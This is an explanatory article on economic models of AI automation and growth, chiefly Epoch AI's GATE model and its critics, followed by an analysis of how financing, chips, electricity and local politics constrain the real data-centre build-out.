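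Sytsma then compares the monthly value with the benefits, such as greater safety, that Tool World would need to offer to be as attractive as Agent World. For a very cautious planner, these benefits equal 1.2 times a year's output. Dividing this by 5 percent a month, he concludes that safety measures would cost more than that amount if they delayed Agent World by more than about 24 months. If the monthly value were smaller, a much longer delay would be acceptable.

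### Limits that the simulation leaves out

The price of compute falls by 15 percent a year regardless of how much the economy buys, and the simulation ends before the price reaches its floor. Sytsma also cites an estimate that computing power per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which implies that the price falls by about 24 percent a year. At that pace, agents would become cheap sooner, but the price would reach its floor around 2042, when the simulated acceleration is strongest.

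Electricity does not appear in the equations either. Sytsma argues that his broad ranges implicitly allow for shortages of power and equipment, but in any one run, the millionth agent needs no more resources than the first. Raising s_C from 0.3 to 5.15 percent eventually makes the compute stock 17 times as valuable relative to output. If the energy needed per operation fell as fast as the price of compute, data centres would still use about 26 times as much power in 2045 as in 2025, not counting any growth that AI adds. Sytsma cites a forecast that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, and acknowledges that power supply could limit the number of agents.

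Two assumptions about labour probably make the acceleration too strong. The first is that agents replace people perfectly, which Sytsma chose to get an upper bound on growth. If people had to keep doing some essential tasks, the weak links described earlier would hold output back just as agents became numerous. The second is that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. According to a July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI, the difficulty of dividing and coordinating research among millions of AI researchers could delay an explosion even after research is automated. If the rate of progress rose only with the square root of research effort, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times faster.

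Sytsma acknowledges that there is little evidence for the inputs, labeling χ, ω and ψ "highly speculative" and the inputs for self-replication "pure speculation". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites his model as an early effort that illustrates the stakes and difficulty of such work. The review concludes that researchers still lack models with validated parameters for linking technical capability to economic change.

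The fixed investment share is the assumption most relevant to the build-out. At 5.15 percent of output a year, the economy spends between half and three quarters of a year's output in total on compute before Agent World pulls away. Investors in the model keep spending this share however little they earn. American investment in computing infrastructure of all kinds was 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so most of the range for s_C lies well above the current level. Real investors would probably spend less if agents stayed expensive and more if agents quickly became profitable, as investors in *GATE* can. This would make slow runs slower and fast runs faster, spreading the possible takeoff dates even further apart.

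## The GATE model, in which the economy chooses how much to build

In *GATE*, as in DICE-AI, an imaginary planner runs the world economy and chooses each year what share of output to spend on compute. Compute lets AI take over tasks from people, and the extra output pays for more investment. The investment share is therefore a result of the model, whereas Sytsma fixes it in advance.

### What the planner decides

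Each year the planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides the compute stock between training new models and running finished ones. In the standard version, the planner knows in advance how much compute each step of automation will take. The planner saves less because well-being a year from now counts 5 percent less than well-being today, and because an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. By default, once consumption per person has doubled, an extra dollar is worth 37 percent as much as before.

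Research makes hardware and software more efficient according to an equation like the earlier one for technology, but its input is money instead of researchers:

growth of efficiency = θ·efficiency^(−φ)·(research spending)^λ

Here θ is a constant and φ measures how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises. λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling spending raises the rate of progress by only 10 percent, and a hundredfold increase does not quite double the rate. Software efficiency starts out growing by 70 percent a year and hardware efficiency by 27.5 percent. Both growth rates fall as efficiency approaches assumed limits of 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for hardware.

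Output in *GATE* depends on the tasks that people and AI perform, with an exponent of 0.65, and on ordinary capital, with an exponent of 0.35. *GATE* combines the tasks with the same kind of weak-link formula as Jones and Tonetti, but uses an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61 instead of 0.3. Tasks that AI cannot yet do therefore limit output less than in their model.

### The FLOP gap

In *GATE*, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the size of the largest training run. The paper measures that size in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and adjusts it for software efficiency. Developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute longer on each task. By default, they can increase this computing up to 100,000 times, and the full increase has the same effect as a training run 316 times larger.

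Let C be the size of the training run including this effect, F the size needed to automate every task, and f₀ the share of tasks already automated. The share of tasks that AI can do is then

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)·(log C − log F + Δ)/Δ

with logarithms to base 10. Δ is the FLOP gap, the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where new automation begins and the point where AI can do everything. Below this range f stays at f₀, and above it f is 1. The concept comes from Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023, the forerunner of *GATE*, in which larger training runs also let AI do more of the economy's tasks.

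By default, f₀ is 10 percent, F is 10^36.5 FLOP and Δ is about 5.9, so each tenfold increase in C automates another 15 percent of tasks. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5×10^25 FLOP. The table shows when automation would reach three milestones if the largest run grew tenfold every year from then on, for the default gap and for the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

| FLOP gap Δ | Years until new automation begins | Years until AI can do 30% of tasks | Years until AI can do all tasks |
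|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 | 8.3 |
| 5.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 8.6 | already under way | 1.6 | 8.3 |

A wider gap lengthens the period of partial automation. Going from 30 percent of tasks to all of them takes 6.7 years with the widest gap and 3.4 with the narrowest. If F stays the same, a wider gap makes automation start earlier and does not change the date of full automation. It delays full automation only if the starting point stays fixed and F rises. In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tried a narrower gap in Epoch AI's online version of the model. The surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, as one would expect if automation starts later.

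F, the compute needed for full automation, is extremely uncertain. Epoch AI takes its default from a study that compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution, and lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP. The online version sets the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between today's largest run and F. At the maximum F, full automation needs about 30,000 times more compute than by default, but new automation begins at only about 100 times more. Even a very pessimistic assumption about full automation therefore delays the first effects on growth only a little.

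The default starting point is also close to the threshold for new automation. If AI can compute for longer on each task, new automation begins once the largest training run reaches about 1.1×10^28 FLOP. The default compute stock for running AI at the start of 2025 performs 10^28 operations a year, so the planner could nearly reach the threshold without buying more chips by putting all of it into one training run for a year. Real developers divide their compute because each trains its own models, and they need much of it to serve customers.

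AI workers need compute too, from 10^15 operations a year per worker on the easiest task to 10^24 on the hardest. An H100 performs about 3×10^22 operations a year. With 2025 software and a large enough training run, a single chip could do the work of about 1,000 people on a task halfway up the scale, while the hardest tasks would need about 30 chips per worker. Sytsma's range starts at 100 chips per worker for every kind of work. This difference helps explain why his two economies usually take 10 to 15 years to separate, while growth in *GATE* surges after two years.

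### Why building quickly costs more

If the planner could buy any amount of hardware at a fixed price, there would be little reason to spread the build-out over many years. *GATE* includes convex adjustment costs, which means that the faster capacity expands, the more each additional unit costs. Let V be the value of the existing compute stock at normal prices, and x the amount of new compute as a fraction of that stock. The bill for the year is

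spending = V/(n·τ)·((1 + τ·x)^n − 1)

The exponent n determines how steeply the cost rises, and the adjustment timescale τ determines how fast the stock can grow before the extra cost becomes serious. By default n is 4 and τ is 2 years. If the economy adds 50 percent to its stock in a year, τ·x is 1 and the cost is V/8·(2^4 − 1), or 1.875·V. That is 3.75 times the 0.5·V that the same hardware would cost at normal prices. Ordinary capital has an exponent of 2 and a timescale of 1 year, so expanding it quickly is much cheaper.

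| Addition in one year (% of the stock) | Average price of compute (normal = 1) | Price of the last unit of compute | Average price of ordinary capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.05 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 4.1 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 3.75 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 27 | 1.5 |

These costs apply to all new hardware, including replacements. Since 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, keeping it constant means paying 2.3 times the normal price. Doubling the stock in a year means buying new hardware equal to 130 percent of it, at 16 times the normal price.

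The cost per unit of new infrastructure depends on the size of the addition relative to the existing stock. Adding 10 units costs 37.5 if the economy already has 20 units worth 1 each, but only 13.4 if it has 100. The reasoning is that a larger industry has more factories, suppliers and trained staff, so the same order strains it less. The extra cost per unit therefore falls as infrastructure expands, provided yearly additions grow more slowly than the stock. If the stock keeps doubling every year, each doubling costs 16 times the normal price, however large the industry has become.

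Adjustment costs make it cheaper to build slowly. Ignoring depreciation, adding 100 units to a stock of 100 costs 1,000 if the economy does it in one year, but 313 in total if it adds 50 units in each of two years. Adjustment costs also weaken the effect of a larger budget. An economy that adds 10 percent to its stock each year and then multiplies its spending by ten gets only 4.3 times as much new hardware. In the earlier sections, tripling the investment share immediately tripled purchases. With adjustment costs like these, a sudden boom would bring takeoff forward by less than those calculations suggest.

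An explanatory note in the paper's appendix seems to misstate the losses from adjustment costs. In its example, the exponent is 2, the timescale is 1 year, and the economy spends an amount equal to the existing stock. According to the note, around 70 percent of this spending is lost. In the equation, spending equals the existing stock V when x + x²/2 = 1, which gives x = 0.73. About 73 percent of the money therefore becomes new capital and 27 percent is lost, so the two shares are probably reversed in the note. With the model's defaults for compute, the loss would be 63 percent.

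The timescale of 2 years is based on 635 chip factory projects, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region, while the exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that the chip supply chain is much harder to expand than other industries. The exponent matters most in a rapid build-out. Doubling the stock in a year costs 4.3 times the normal price with an exponent of 3, and 24 times with an exponent of 5.

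### The default run

Despite these costs, the planner immediately spends heavily on AI development. The announcement of *GATE* puts this spending at 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and calls it unrealistic. A later Epoch AI article about the model's results, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), gives 24 percent, or about $25 trillion in 2025. Much of the money comes out of investment in ordinary capital. DICE-AI implied a similar sum for 2025.

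In the model, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, a figure that Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely to come true. In general, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks, and it passes 30 percent, the level they call explosive, when AI can do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The more cautious result in the announcement is that even with modest returns to research, the world could assemble enough effective compute within two decades to automate most tasks.

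The growth rate at 30 percent automation depends on how fast the economy gets there. Suppose AI labour is unlimited on every task that AI can do, and people move to the remaining tasks. With the default elasticity, going from 10 to 30 percent automation then raises output by 51 percent, or by 89 percent after ordinary capital has caught up. Growth is very fast if this takes three years, but automation adds only about 3 percentage points a year if it takes 20. The early surge in *GATE* therefore depends on compute growing fast enough to automate a fifth of all tasks in a few years.

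Potlogea and Ho attribute the spending to the wages of all the world's workers, about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI could earn after full automation. Suppose spending more today made an annual gain of that size start in ten years instead of eleven. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the extra year would be worth about $30 trillion today. If people were twice as rich by then, the planner would still value it at about $11 trillion. Starting the gain even earlier would justify more spending, and full automation would eventually produce far more than today's wages.

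Much of the initial spending might cover the extra cost of building quickly rather than the hardware itself. Epoch AI assumes that only about a tenth of the world's theoretical AI compute was available in 2025. If the simulation applies the adjustment-cost equation to that tenth, 10^28 operations a year, the existing stock is worth only $10 billion at normal prices. Spending $25 trillion on hardware in a year would then add $54 billion worth of chips, about 5.4 times the existing stock. If the simulation started from the paper's highest cited estimate for all AI hardware, 3×10^29 operations a year, the same money would buy eleven times as much. The amount of hardware that early spending can deliver therefore depends heavily on the starting stock, which nobody knows precisely.

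Real economies spend far less, and Potlogea and Ho say they cannot identify the main reason. Companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, and they do not know how much AI will be able to automate. They may also expect regulation or special taxes on AI profits, or doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work. Investors may find it hard to believe in a future so unlike the past. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see.

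Potlogea and Ho still take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they add that AI's harms count against this conclusion. The argument is weak. The planner spends $25 trillion because automation is so fast and lucrative in the model, and the same assumptions produce the 23 percent growth in 2027 that Potlogea and Ho reject. If automation comes later or costs more, the best level of investment today is lower. Low actual investment could equally be a sign that the model's assumptions about the next few years are too optimistic.

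### Uncertain investors, research spillovers and displaced workers

Epoch AI built three optional additions to the model because the default results looked too aggressive. The first accounts for research spillovers. A company that discovers a better training method usually cannot keep competitors from learning it, so it does less research than is best for society. With this option, the planner acts as if only part of each research dollar had any effect.

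In the runs that Potlogea and Ho describe, this part is one tenth, but the initial AI investment barely changes. The small exponent on research spending probably explains much of this. If each dollar counts as ten cents, expected progress falls only by a factor of 10^0.14, or about 28 percent. (The formula printed in the technical paper for the return on an extra research dollar leaves out a division, and would even make research look more attractive.) The option also leaves the return on buying hardware unchanged, and it does not let the planner learn from experience, so the economy follows its original plan even when research works better than expected.

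The second option makes investors uncertain about how far automation can go. The planner considers several automation functions that are identical until some of them level off. Potlogea and Ho assume a 50 percent chance that automation stops at 30 percent of tasks and a 50 percent chance that it eventually reaches all of them. With the default FLOP gap, the planner learns which is true only after compute has grown about another 10,000-fold. Until then, a hardware boom might end in a large stock of underused chips, so the best plan is to invest more cautiously.

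Together with the research option, uncertainty lowers the initial investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. It can delay automation but never prevents it, because Epoch AI requires the true function to reach full automation. The uncertainty option therefore measures how the planner's fear of a stall affects the outcome when AI eventually succeeds, but doesn't estimate the chance that a build-out ends in disappointment.

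The third option prevents people from finding other work once AI takes over their tasks. By default, they move immediately to tasks that AI cannot do. In the calculation above, going from 10 to 30 percent automation would then raise output by 29 percent with the option on, instead of 51 percent, before ordinary capital adjusts. The loss is largest in the middle of the transition, when many people have lost their old tasks and the tasks AI cannot do still limit output. Once AI can do everything, output no longer depends on which tasks people do. Reality lies somewhere between the two cases, because people can find new work, but retraining, searching for jobs and moving house take time.

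With all three options switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, similar to the fastest growth East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that the usual objections slow growth less than they had expected. But the model still assumes that enough compute can automate every task, so the three options only test how much friction delays the takeoff.

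### What the reviewers objected to

Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand, both before and after studying the model. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the online version allowed and still got growth of 10 percent by 2030. He argues that a model for planning should be able to produce a future without a takeoff. Growth stays high under these settings partly because raising the compute needed for full automation hardly changes when automation starts.

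Their other main objection is to the planner, because in a race several laboratories train similar models. Benzell suggests accounting for this by dividing the compute available for training by five. With the default FLOP gap, this would lower the share of automated tasks by about 11 percentage points at a given level of total compute. If training runs grow tenfold a year, it would delay automation by about eight months. Duplication on this scale matters much less than a change in how fast compute grows.

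The planner's savings decisions are harder to defend. *GATE* treats the world as a single household, but automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments can also change total saving by running deficits or by paying for data centres themselves. Benzell would prefer a saving rate that users set directly, much as Sytsma fixes the investment share. Users could then see how strongly the takeoff date depends on the saving rate, though the model would no longer explain why investors build ahead of demand.

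Benzell and Fradkin also doubt that one elasticity fits every pair of tasks. Two tasks may substitute easily for each other while a third is a weak link, so Benzell recommends a lower elasticity than the default. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, going from 10 to 30 percent automation raises output by 26 percent instead of 51 percent before ordinary capital adjusts. Physical work adds another delay because it requires building robots, but *GATE* treats AI labour as a perfect substitute for people even in mining or construction.

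The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, likewise considers its fixed relationship between people and AI one of its most important limitations. An AI system that first does routine work for an experienced professional may later supervise or replace that professional, so the value of human work could rise and then fall. New tasks for people may also appear. Golub thinks such changes could alter the model's main predictions about automation. He would like to see how taxes and subsidies affect the investment path, and he questions whether companies do too little AI research, since they do not bear all the harm it could cause either.

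Golub also asked for a clearer account of the cost of running large models. *GATE* assumes that a larger training run makes difficult tasks cheaper to run, but developers usually charge the most for their largest models. Both can be true if a large model solves a problem in fewer steps, but the paper gives little evidence of how much this saves. If the saving is smaller than assumed, AI workers will be more expensive on difficult tasks, and the economy will need more infrastructure before these workers affect output.

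Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also wrote a review for Epoch AI, objects that the model is too conservative. He thinks it describes better than earlier models how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories, but he could not easily tell what else it adds to Davidson's. His main complaint is that its assumptions in effect leave out AI systems that think much faster or better than people. When he ran the model's 95th-percentile scenario, progress was much slower than in his own median forecast.

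The research equation supports his point. In *GATE*, AI speeds up research mainly by raising output, which pays for more research, but extra research spending has little effect. The technological loop, in which better software supplies more researchers, is therefore almost absent. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that the model cannot show the software explosion people usually imagine, which happens without a similar explosion in the whole economy. They also point out that AI in the model never improves technology outside computing, which makes growth slower than it might be.

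Potlogea and Ho respond to the criticism from both sides by arguing for moderate confidence. They think the results are evidence against near-certainty that explosive growth is impossible, but that the model has too many gaps to justify near-certainty that it will happen. The technical paper acknowledges several of the objections. It describes the model's treatment of human and AI labour as quite simplified, lists new tasks and competition between companies among the omissions, and notes that data shortages could delay automation.

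Numerical errors are a further risk. The computer searches for the best 160-year plan by trial and improvement, and Epoch AI warns that for some settings the search can return a misleading answer. A surprising takeoff date may therefore come from the search procedure and have no economic cause. Epoch AI advises users to change a setting slightly and see whether the results change a lot.

The technical paper on *GATE* also cites research suggesting that moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. In the default run, full automation needs a physical training run of about 10^30 FLOP, inside that range, even with the maximum help from software and from longer computing per task. The model has no separate limit for data movement, electricity or chip manufacturing. The adjustment-cost formula has to represent every physical obstacle to the build-out,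 apart from a distant cap on the heat that computers can give off.

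## What limits infrastructure spending in practice

The planner in *GATE* spends about a quarter of world output on AI in the first year. Real companies have to raise the money, obtain chips and electricity, and get permission to build. Difficulty with any of these can delay the build-out, but only some of them can limit spending permanently.

### The cost of the planned build-out

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference in September 2026, estimates that a 200-megawatt data-center campus in the United States costs $8.2 billion. The building accounts for $2.2 billion, new power infrastructure for $0.4 billion and computing equipment for $5.6 billion. Such a campus draws about as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. At the same cost per megawatt, a one-gigawatt campus would cost about $41 billion.

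Van Nieuwerburgh projects that developers will complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. Investment would total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, averaging 3.63 percent of GDP a year. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 gigawatts cost $7.5 trillion, so more than a quarter of the money would go to campuses that are still unfinished in 2032. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put the total at $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent of GDP a year, based on announced and planned projects. Developers may still cancel some projects, so the total is a better guide to their plans than to what they will build.

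If the whole AI build-out goes ahead, it will take a larger share of the economy than any earlier American infrastructure boom. According to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, railways took 2.2 percent of GDP a year in the late 1800s, and the interstate highways and the telecommunications boom of the 1990s took a little over 1 percent each.

However, railway companies could use their track for decades, while two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which may need replacing much sooner. At today's prices, 183 gigawatts of data centres would contain about $5.1 trillion of this equipment. If it lost 30 percent of its value a year, replacing the losses would cost $1.5 trillion annually, more than the average of $1.3 trillion a year that Van Nieuwerburgh projects for the build-out itself. At 10 percent, replacement would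 cost $0.5 trillion a year. Falling chip prices would reduce both figures, but maintaining the same capacity after 2032 would still take a lot of money.

### Spending more than the companies earn

Until recently, the largest builders could pay for data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash their existing businesses bring in. The capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed the companies' combined operating cash flow for the first time. *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post from the New York Fed, reports that the largest technology firms' capital spending had already exceeded their operating cash flow in a single quarter, the third of 2025.

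*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how much the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. The table shows their plans at three points in the year, in billions of dollars.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
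| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their plans leave at most $225 billion for the fourth quarter, only slightly more than they spent in the third.

Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after capital spending. Alphabet's fell from $24.5 billion to minus $9.1 billion in a year. AI also threatens some of the businesses that pay for it. Growth in Alphabet's revenue from search and related services slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third, partly because users read AI summaries instead of clicking on links. Growth also slowed in Amazon's retail and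 advertising businesses, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026).

The companies make up the difference with outside financing. Morgan Stanley expects the large cloud companies (hyperscalers) to borrow more than $400 billion in 2026, up from $165 billion in 2025, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling new shares, and Meta is considering a $95 billion share sale.

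Lenders and shareholders therefore now limit spending, rather than operating cash flow. They can change their minds faster than a company's cash flow changes. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results, even though it had not changed its spending plan.

### How leases and private credit raise the ceiling

A technology company can use a data centre without paying for it upfront. A developer sets up a separate company, called a special-purpose vehicle, to build and own the data centre. The technology company signs a long lease, and the vehicle borrows against the future rent. Lenders accept the arrangement because the largest technology companies have investment-grade credit ratings, meaning rating agencies consider them unlikely to default. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating, so they get much of their compute through larger companies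 that can borrow more easily.

Much of the debt comes from private credit funds, which lend investors' money to borrowers without going through banks or the public bond market. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' extra computing needs will require $2.9 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2028, more than half of it from outside investors. In that projection, debt covers about 40 percent of the total, and private credit supplies about $800 billion of that debt.

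Individual projects carry more debt than this average suggests. The technology companies mostly pay for the chips themselves, while lenders often cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of buildings and power infrastructure. A developer with $10 billion can build data centres worth $10 billion without borrowing, or $40 billion if lenders cover 75 percent of the cost. But if it borrows that much, a 25 percent fall in the data centres' value would wipe out its whole stake, instead of a quarter of it.

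A company can use a data centre without owning most of it. Meta, for example, has sold 80 percent of the equity in its Hyperion campus, which will have a capacity of about two gigawatts. The investment is around $30 billion, or about $15 billion per gigawatt. That is close to the $13 billion per gigawatt that Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply for buildings and power alone, so the $30 billion probably excludes the chips. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* describes a Meta-linked project with roughly $27 billion of debt in special-purpose vehicles, which keeps the borrowing off Meta's balance sheet.

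These structures raise the ceiling on spending because they reach pension funds and other investors who would not build data centres themselves, but they do not reduce the risk that AI earns too little. A few technology companies rent many of the projects, so if one of them decided to rent less, many lenders could be hurt at once. AI chips are also weaker collateral than aircraft and other equipment that lenders have financed in the past, because the chips become obsolete sooner. Lenders who lost money on existing projects would probably lend less for new ones, which would lower the ceiling when the technology companies most needed outside money.

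Some lenders were already worried by the summer of 2026. In late July, insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, cost about 8.55 percent of the insured sum per year. IBTimes UK reports that this price implies roughly a 50 percent chance of default within five years. Investors also demanded higher returns for lending to Google, Amazon and Meta. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, had judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but warned that the boom depends on AI firms meeting high earnings expectations.

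Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in annual revenue by 2032 to give investors the return they expect. OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in about $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow roughly 80 percent annually to reach that figure. AI companies' revenue has recently grown faster than that, but $3.7 trillion is about a tenth of the average American GDP that his figures imply for the period. Customers abroad would pay part of it. The rest would have to replace other spending or come from higher output, so the limit on financing depends partly on the economic gains the build-out is supposed to bring.

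### How an overvalued boom could pay off

If investors expect too much from AI, one would think that the build-out ends when they find out. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, a working paper, describes conditions under which such a boom would still leave the economy permanently richer. In the notation used so far, his production function is

Y = A·K^a·N^(1−a), with N = 1 + γ·K_C

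Human labour is fixed at 1, and γ is the labour that one unit of AI capital supplies. AI capital has a maximum, which depends on data, power and the amount of AI that organisations can absorb.

When an economy has little capital, AI is not worth using. The number of workers stays the same, so each extra machine earns less than the last. Above a certain amount of capital, owners divide new investment between ordinary machines and AI. The AI adds labour as fast as the number of machines grows, so the return on capital stops falling. The return falls again once AI capital reaches its maximum.

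The return that owners require also changes. In the model, owners value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer, so they accept a lower return. In the long run they require

required return = ρ/(1 + θ·W)

where W is their wealth, ρ their impatience and θ the strength of their wish to be wealthy. The next table uses Caballero's example, whose numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. The required earnings include depreciation.

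| Total capital (low state = 100) | Yearly earnings per 100 units of capital | Earnings that owners require |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.11 | 9.11 |
| 103.5 (AI becomes worth using) | 8.90 | 9.04 |
| 111 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 125 (AI reaches its maximum) | 8.90 | 8.68 |
| 133 | 8.56 | 8.56 |

The capital stock can settle at 100, where the economy uses no AI, or at 133, where it uses as much AI as it can. Between 100 and 111, capital earns less than owners require. Investors who value it correctly pay so little for it that new investment falls short of depreciation, and the stock shrinks back to 100. Above 111, the stock grows to 133 even without investor optimism. An economy that starts at 100 stays there even if every investor knows about the higher state, because no path of correct prices leads from 100 to 133.

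Now suppose that investors overestimate the return on capital. They bid up its price, and companies respond by investing more. To start the move from 100 in this example, investors must overestimate the yearly return by more than 0.29 percentage points. The error they need shrinks as AI capital accumulates, and reaches zero at 111. Meanwhile, disappointing returns teach investors that they were wrong, so after t years their error is

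x_t = x_0/(1 + h·t)

where x_0 is the initial error and h the speed of learning. Caballero shows two cases, both with an initial error of 5 percentage points. In one, the error takes 20 years to halve, and capital passes 111 while investors are still optimistic enough. Prices later come down, but the capital remains and the economy moves on to the high state. In the other case, the error halves within a year and the boom ends before capital reaches 111. Prices then drop sharply, and the stock gradually wears down to 100.

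In the model, a failed boom never pushes wages below their starting level. Owners bear the cost, since they consume less to pay for the investment and then lose money when prices fall. Interest rates rise during the boom but end up lower than before if the boom succeeds (about 2.6 percent, down from 3.0, in the example).

With Caballero's numbers, output is about 11 percent higher in the high state than in the low state, and wages are 3.5 percent higher. Technology is constant, so growth stops once the economy reaches the high state. In the model, a compute stock could outlast the boom that paid for it, but a takeoff would still require the feedback loops described earlier.

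The result also depends heavily on how people save. If owners did not save more as they got richer, the economy would generally have only one steady state. Workers in the model save nothing. In the model, all capital depreciates at 5 percent a year. Chips depreciate far faster, so a real boom would need more spending to reach the threshold and would leave less capital behind if it failed. The model's owners also finance the boom without debt, but Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that the opacity of today's special-purpose vehicles reminded him of the subprime mortgage crisis, in which losses spread far beyond the original investors.

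An overvalued boom may fail, as the railway and telecommunications booms did for many of their investors. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) concludes that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the industry, such as speculative data-centre projects and application companies with thin profits. It cites evidence that a steep rise in an industry's share prices makes a crash more likely but does not necessarily lower average returns. Caballero's model is compatible with this evidence, but he does not estimate whether the threshold exists in the actual economy or where it would lie. Until a boom ends, high prices and low returns look much the same whether it will succeed or fail.

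### Chips and electricity

When chips are scarce, extra spending at first raises their price, because manufacturers cannot immediately make more. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $75.2 billion in one quarter. They attribute part of the leading infrastructure companies' income to "bottleneck rents", the extra profit a supplier earns while customers have few alternatives. Google says demand for its data centres exceeds supply.

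A chip shortage mainly delays the build-out, because high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. In the data behind *GATE*, new chip factories took about two years from construction to production. If demand doubled again during those two years, there would be another shortage when the new factories opened. Most of the computing budget goes to servers that combine AI chips with their own memory, so a shortage of either part delays the whole server.

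Electricity is harder to expand. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft explains that grid capacity, transmission access and permits can take several years to secure, and it treats electricity as the main constraint in many locations. Developers can avoid the worst delays by building where power is available. This works best for training, which can take place far from users. Services that must respond quickly need data centres closer to their users.

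The cost of the power infrastructure is not the obstacle, because it makes up only 5 percent of the cost of the 200-megawatt campus. Tripling it would raise the total by about 10 percent. But if the $5.6 billion of computing equipment arrived a year before the electricity and lost 30 percent of its value in that time, the delay would cost $1.7 billion, about four times the cost of the power infrastructure. Developers therefore have good reason to pay extra for a faster connection.

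Total demand for electricity may still be too large. Running constantly at full load, 183 gigawatts of data centres would use about 1,600 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as all American homes. Wang and Chen cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The increase equals about 53 gigawatts running constantly. The projections have different end dates and data centres do not always run at full load, which explains some of the gap. But the gap is so large that either electricity use will surge after 2030 or developers will finish far fewer American data centres than planned.

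A three-year wait for a grid connection only delays a project, but electricity caps the build-out if utilities and equipment makers can add only a fixed number of gigawatts each year. That cap would resemble the fixed budget in the earlier comparison of spending limits, although more efficient chips would still get more computing out of each gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh's projection requires about 26 gigawatts a year for seven years, in a country that now has about 57 gigawatts in total.

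Late delivery has so far had only a small visible effect on spending. Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, according to Fitzgerald. That is about 3 percent of the plan, and Microsoft may still spend much of the money later.

### Local opposition and the 2026 elections

Local governments can block a data centre even when it has funding and a power supply. Many residents object to the strain on local resources, and CNA reports that some localities have become more reluctant to host data centres. One refusal rarely limits national spending, because the developer can try another county or state, but it adds costs and delays, especially if the next site has a weaker grid connection.

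Opposition to data centres would cap construction if enough places refused them at once. The November 2026 midterm elections made this more likely but far from certain. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026) reports that economists and investors expect the Democrats' large gains to make data centres slower and more expensive to build. They do not expect construction to stop, because some Democratic politicians support a moratorium on new data centres while others favour milder rules.

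Even a strict moratorium would take time to affect the compute stock if it spared projects that already had permits. About 36 gigawatts were under construction in the United States in early 2026, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft. That is well over a year of building at the pace his later projection requires. Investors might react sooner, since the value of a new project depends on whether its owner can expand later.

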